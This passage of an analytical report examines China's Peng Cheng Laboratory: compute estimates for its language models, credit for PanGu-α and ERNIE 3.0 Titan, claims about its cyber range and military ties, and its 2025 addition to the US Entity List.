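- 200-billion version: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- 7-billion version: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The larger version is the more natural reading, because the developers go on to promote it as a "seed application" for the network. The laboratory also had enough hardware to train it. Training would take about 33 days on the whole of Cloud Brain II at 40 percent of peak, or under four months if the laboratory used only the 30 percent of running time that it does not give to outsiders.

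The table compares the models at six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| PanGu-α, usual estimate | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.2 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 0.16 |
| PanGu-α, from its settings table | 207 billion | 409 billion | 2.0 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
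| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.84 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| PengCheng Mind, if the 200-billion version | 200 billion | 1 trillion | 5 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.8 |
| PengCheng Mind, if the 7-billion version | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 0.13 |

On the generous assumption, PengCheng Mind used nearly four times as much compute as GPT-3. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times as much as PengCheng Mind. The developers published no benchmark scores with their description of PengCheng Mind, and the model came too late for Ding and Xiao's sample, so its quality is even harder to judge than PanGu-α's.

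### Who gets the credit

Ding and Xiao's table lists four developers of PanGu-α: Huawei, the start-up Recurrent AI, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory. Their text, however, attributes the model to "Huawei's PanGu team", and their paragraph on the laboratory mentions only its computing support for Titan. MERICS instead stresses the laboratory's infrastructure, Cloud Brain.

The laboratory contributed researchers as well as chips, but both accounts leave out the researchers. Zeng and colleagues list no affiliations, but they thank Peking University, two Huawei units and the laboratory. Their first-named author, Wei Zeng, is almost certainly the Wei Zeng who signed the Titan paper eight months later as a member of Peng Cheng Laboratory. Four of the Titan paper's 29 authors came from the laboratory, including its director, Gao Wen, and Yang Xiang, one of the three authors credited with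 equal contributions.

The companies still contributed more to the models than the laboratory did. Huawei designed the chips, the framework and the job-management platform for PanGu-α. Baidu supplied Titan's design, its framework and 25 of its authors. The laboratory's share of the computing is also less certain than MERICS suggests. Zeng and colleagues do not name the owner of their cluster, though Cloud Brain II is the most likely candidate, since it used the same type of chip and had opened six months earlier. Sun and colleagues do not say how much of Titan's training took place in Shenzhen. It is fairest to call PanGu-α a joint project, and Titan a Baidu model that the laboratory helped to train.

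### State laboratories and private firms

MERICS calls the support of state laboratories "crucial", a stronger word than Ding and Xiao's "significant". In Peng Cheng Laboratory's case, the best argument for "crucial" concerns chips. Only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's sample came from developers who explicitly did not use Nvidia hardware. PanGu-α was one of them, and Titan ran partly on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei needed someone to try its chips on very large models, and companies that could still buy Nvidia's had little reason to do so.

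"Crucial" overstates Peng Cheng Laboratory's role in the models themselves, because Chinese companies would have had models of this size in 2021 without it. Inspur trained Yuan 1.0 that year on 2,128 graphics processors, using about five times the compute usually estimated for PanGu-α, and no state laboratory was among its developers. Alibaba built several of the other large models in the sample.

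BAAI has a better claim to lasting influence. In 2022 it developed GLM-130B with Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, then a young company. By early 2025 Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus was near the top of Epoch AI's database *Compute-intensive models*, at an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25. Both estimates are rough, since Epoch inferred the figure for GLM-4-Plus from its benchmark scores and marked the one for Doubao-pro as speculative. But they are 20 to 30 times the highest plausible figure for PengCheng Mind, too large a difference for ordinary estimation errors to explain.

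Companies also developed most large AI models more generally. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models that had used more than 10^23 FLOP by the spring of 2024. Industry alone developed 71 of them, and government institutions developed two. Nineteen of the 81 were Chinese.

In 2026 the developers of China's best models are companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. Baidu is the most useful comparison because it once worked with the laboratory on model development. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang and 437 co-authors, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that handles text, images, audio and video, and carries the byline of Baidu's ERNIE team. Baidu then made ERNIE 5.1 by extracting a smaller model from the family it had trained for 5.0, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*. The ERNIE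 5.0 byline does not rule out borrowed computing power, but Baidu no longer presents its main model as a joint effort.

The laboratory's connection with DeepSeek is looser still. It hosts R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, and runs it for users. Hosting R1 does not make the laboratory one of its developers, because DeepSeek had already trained the model and published its parameters for anyone to download. The service helps researchers who have no chips of their own, but many commercial cloud companies began offering the same service within weeks.

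## Case three: the cyber range and the US export blacklist

Security concerns about Peng Cheng Laboratory start from China's policy of military-civil fusion. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it a national strategy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) that an older policy under Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Under fusion, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is also supposed to draw on civilian research, and civilian firms are supposed to compete for its contracts. A civilian laboratory can therefore serve the policy without building a weapon, which makes its military role hard to judge from outside.

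In the laboratory's case, the argument is mostly about its cyber range. Operators usually build these simulated networks from virtual machines (software copies of computers) to imitate a large network cheaply. Some add real equipment, such as the controllers that run a power station. Owning a range is not evidence of planning attacks, because defenders use ranges to rehearse their response to an attack, though attackers can also use them to test whether their malware works and whether antivirus software catches it.

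### Cary's evidence

In *Downrange*, Cary (2022) found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built or were building cyber ranges. Cary then examined five with ties to the military or the security services, including the laboratory's, and left out general-purpose ranges. Cary chose the five for these ties, so they can't be used to estimate how common such ties are among Chinese ranges.

The laboratory had cyber ranges for industrial control systems, smart cars, general cybersecurity and AI. Cary learned of them largely from the laboratory's web pages and tender notices. Qi An Xin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, won the contract to build the AI range, and the smart-car range is a joint project with an automotive research centre in Tianjin. The laboratory also held a conference on range technology in 2019 and co-hosted a cybersecurity competition in 2021. All of this is consistent with an effort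 to protect factories and cars.

Cary writes in the executive summary that the laboratory "is using a supercomputer to research" AI's application to cybersecurity, but writes more cautiously in the main text that it "aims to provide" computing resources for such work.

The research itself is plausible. Engineers can represent a network as an attack graph, a map of its machines and the weaknesses that lead from one to the next. A program tries different routes across the map and earns a reward when it reaches its target without alerting the defenders. Over many attempts, it learns which routes defenders are least likely to notice. The results could help someone either attack the network or close those routes.

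AI chips like those in Cloud Brain II can train such a program, but a range's virtual machines run on ordinary processors. The laboratory issued a separate tender for the AI range's hardware in April 2020, so the range probably doesn't run on Cloud Brain. The tender's date also conflicts with Cary's statement that the laboratory issued these contracts within months of opening in 2019. The laboratory opened in 2018, about two years before the tender.

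The partnerships are better documented. Cary took them from a list on the laboratory's website and gives the same totals as IMR Media. The list includes the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two state-owned arms makers, China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation and China Electronics Technology Group. It also includes Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which Cary links to state-sponsored hacking and which agreed in 2017 to help a branch of the PLA develop "new combat forces". But the list has civilian companies too, such as the genomics firm BGI. It is good evidence of formal relationships but not of what the partners do together.

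Peng Cheng Laboratory's original main base was at the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group that McFaul and colleagues describe as having deep ties to the PLA and the arms industry. Cary and MERICS both leave out this connection, which may be the laboratory's closest to the defence sector. Sharing a campus doesn't make the laboratory's research military, but it is a more concrete link than a name on a list of 59 partners.

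Cary gives most weight to Li Jianhua, a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor who runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory that studies AI for cyberattack and defence. In a 2018 article, Li recommended ranges that could copy a network quickly, with AI to help detect intrusions and make decisions. Cary treats Li's "involvement" in Peng Cheng Laboratory as a sign that its range is sophisticated and perhaps military. However, Cary names no post or project that Li has there and gives no source for the involvement. The sources cited for Li are Li's article and two earlier reports by Cary on other subjects. The documented link is between Peng Cheng Laboratory and Li's university.

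Cary concludes that the range "may be used by the PLA to practice offensive operations", based on Li's involvement, the university's history, the laboratory's technical capabilities and its military partners. A summary box a few pages earlier contains a stronger claim, that state hacking teams "will likely" use the laboratory actively. "May" fits the evidence better, because all four points concern the opportunity to use the range and none is a record of use.

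Cary did find something close to a record of use for another range in the survey. An executive of the company that supplies such ranges said that PLA teams had competed on the Chengdu range. Cary has no comparable statement about Peng Cheng Laboratory.

### MERICS's additions

In 2025 MERICS wrote that the laboratory's range "is believed to be used" by the PLA to practise offensive operations. MERICS does not say who believes this. The rest of the sentence is almost identical to Cary's, including the description of the range as one of China's most sophisticated. The most likely explanation is that Cary's "may be" became "is believed to be" without new evidence of PLA use.

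MERICS adds that Fang Binxing, the computer scientist known as the father of China's Great Firewall internet censorship system, was behind the creation of the range. It says he has called for China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret, effective and robust. This is more relevant than Li's article because it directly connects the range to someone who wanted better attacks, but it doesn't show what happened there. MERICS says only that Fang's views lend credibility to the "hypothesis" that the work may not be solely defensive.

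The profile also covers surveillance. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, wants to redesign the "City Brain", a system that analyses data from across a city to help manage it. MERICS traces the concept to combat decision-making in the US Air Force. Gao's version is meant to use less computing power, organise data better and handle tasks not defined in advance. Such a system could direct traffic or follow a person from camera to camera, so concern about surveillance is reasonable. But MERICS describes a research aim and cites no surveillance system that the laboratory has supplied to the police.

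MERICS also counts around 410 scientists at the laboratory in fields designated "frontier and strategic", and infers that they are likely to aid military-civil fusion directly. The count does not support this inference, because a field such as AI for networks covers civilian telecommunications as well as drones. MERICS would need to know about the scientists' projects or funders to tell how many do military work.

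The laboratory's researchers wrote 556 AI papers with Europe-based colleagues between 2017 and 2022. In a broader study of the same years, MERICS found nearly 37,000 joint European-Chinese AI papers. If the two counts used the same method, the laboratory had a part in about 1.5 percent of them, which is a lot for an institution that opened in 2018. Some of these researchers probably also worked at one of its partner universities, in which case the laboratory contributed less than the count suggests.

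The papers show that contact was routine, but they don't show that any of them helped the Chinese military. MERICS is concerned about such contact beyond this laboratory. *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses*, a Science|Business article on the broader study, reported that the EU's research programme had moved away from industrially sensitive projects with China, but that several EU-funded collaborations with military-linked Chinese universities were still running.

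### The military contracts

Procurement records offer a more direct test of military work. McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Their report does not mention Peng Cheng Laboratory, but they found contracts for several of its partners, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong and 90 for China Electronics Technology Group. The Seven Sons, which include the Harbin Institute of Technology, together won 114.

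This is only weak evidence that the laboratory does no military work. The researchers name only a fraction of the 1,560 winners. The laboratory is unlikely to have won many contracts, because 51 of the 55 research institutions that won at least two were universities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is presumably one of the other four. But the laboratory could be among the many bodies that won a single contract. The data also exclude classified contracts and lack some unclassified ones from early 2023.

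The researchers' search method is a bigger problem in this case. They sorted notices partly by keywords in the titles, and the keywords that counted against a notice included 靶场 ("range") and 通信 ("communication"). The first was presumably meant to remove shooting ranges, but it also means a cyber range, and communication is the laboratory's main field. A person checked a notice when the keywords and a language model disagreed, so some of these contracts may have been kept, but the method was still likely to miss the kind of contract this laboratory would win. It also couldn't detect PLA teams using the range under a partnership without a contract.

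### The Entity List decision

On 6 January 2025, the US Commerce Department added 13 organisations, 11 of them Chinese, to its export blacklist, including Peng Cheng Laboratory, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). Exporters then needed a licence to send the laboratory anything covered by US export rules, from an AI chip to an ordinary server. Officials would review each application under a "presumption of denial", meaning they expect to refuse it. The laboratory's entry lists several addresses in Shenzhen and one in Songbei, a district of Harbin.

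A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the list. To add one, it needs "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe the organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

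The committee gave one set of reasons for seven Chinese bodies together. They had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation. They also had "demonstrable ties to activities of concern", including:

- developing hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound
- designing and modelling vehicles in hypersonic flight
- using proprietary software to model the design of weapons and the damage they do
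- otherwise supporting military-civil fusion

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not state which of the seven did what. In the same document, it is more specific about other companies, accusing Chengdu RML Technology, for example, of supplying the PLA with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems.

Peng Cheng Laboratory may have done the modelling, but this is a guess. It is plausible because the laboratory has large computers and four of the other six have optics or optoelectronics in their names. Simulations of flight normally need 64-bit arithmetic, however, and Cloud Brain II was built for 16-bit. The laboratory has also had a connection to the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which is better suited to such work.

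The decision shows that a majority of the committee thought the laboratory met the legal test, and that the US government publicly accused it, along with six others, of seeking American goods for military purposes. The government did not specify the items, the dates or the military user. It may have classified evidence, but outsiders can't assess it.

The decision also doesn't confirm Cary's inference about the range, because the published reasons include nothing about cyberattacks, and there is nothing in them about AI models either. Nine days later, the same agency listed ten other Chinese bodies explicitly for advancing military modernisation through AI research, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The agency was evidently willing to give AI research as a reason, so its absence from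 the earlier decision is some evidence that PanGu-α and the laboratory's other models were not the main concern.

### After the listing

China's Commerce Ministry objected the next day. It accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, and promised "necessary measures" to protect the Chinese organisations, according to Xinhua's *China opposes addition of 11 firms in U.S. 'entity list'* (2025). Its statement did not name the laboratory or address the accusation about hypersonic weapons. The laboratory does not appear to have replied publicly.

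Despite the listing, the laboratory in 2026 opened the first part of Cloud Brain III, which a Chinese report described as domestic computing power. The listing may still have had an effect, since without it the laboratory might have built faster or bought better equipment.

The listing probably had little effect on the laboratory's access to AI chips, though, because the October 2022 controls already covered Nvidia's best ones. It mainly extended restrictions to goods below those limits, such as ordinary servers, measuring instruments and engineering software. The instruments and software may matter more than the chips to a laboratory whose main field is communications. There are no public figures on what the laboratory has had to replace.

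Foreign contact also continued. Zhu (2026), in *鹏城实验室成果亮相2026国际电信联盟全球峰会*, reported that the laboratory exhibited at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, which the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, helped to organise. It showed a prototype base station for 6G mobile networks, a translation platform, and a system for monitoring financial firms' algorithms. The monitoring system won a first prize. A representative said that the laboratory wanted more scientific cooperation in Europe, more influence over international standards, and foreign members for a planned world alliance of computing networks.

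The Entity List restricts exports, so it doesn't forbid any of this, and US export rules generally don't cover openly published research. But institutions can react more strongly than the law requires. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced a ban on papers from any organisation under US sanctions, which would probably have covered the laboratory. Reuters' Baptista reported that the organisers withdrew the rule and apologised within days, after China's largest federation for technology professionals called a boycott. NeurIPS's current rules, *Institutional Eligibility*, bar only people and bodies on a separate, stricter list, the Specially Designated Nationals. Some of the damage lasted. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding for the conference, and some Chinese scientists refused to help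 with its reviews.

### The argument over export controls

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls deny computing power to research that helps the Chinese military. Critics reply that the controls drive Chinese buyers to domestic chips, which funds the companies that will replace American suppliers.

Supporters of the blacklisting can point to how the laboratory shares its machines. Outsiders get most of Cloud Brain II's running time, and the laboratory's partners include a military university, so an American company that sold it chips would have little chance of finding out who used them. Refusing the sale also costs the United States little, because the laboratory already relied on Huawei's Ascend chips and was unlikely to buy much from Nvidia.

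Ascend chips have also depended on foreign suppliers. Huawei designed the ones in Cloud Brain II, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC almost certainly made them, in the last months before US rules cut off that supply in September 2020. Controls on chip manufacturing can therefore limit even a laboratory that buys only Chinese-designed chips.

Critics can reply that by 2025 the laboratory no longer needed much that the blacklist could deny it. The laboratory had run a large Ascend machine for more than four years, and Baidu's engineers had adapted their software to it. Each such project made Ascend easier for later customers to use.

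But the dates make it harder to blame the controls for the laboratory's choice of Huawei chips. It opened Cloud Brain II two years before the 2022 controls and more than four years before its own listing. Earlier American pressure may have influenced it, since Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and the laboratory was already preparing to lose access to GitHub. But Huawei was also one of its founding partners and might well have supplied the chips anyway. The laboratory is better evidence that Chinese institutions were preparing for controls than that the controls of 2022 or 2025 pushed them to use Chinese chips.

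The list also covers few of the PLA's civilian suppliers, which is a further difficulty for supporters. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the research institutions and nontraditional companies in their data were not under US sanctions, even though they had won military AI contracts. They favour restrictions based on evidence about each organisation, and warn that blanket limits on research with Chinese universities could also harm American science. Peng Cheng Laboratory, by contrast, is subject to one of the strictest licence policies, though no published contract ties it to the PLA.
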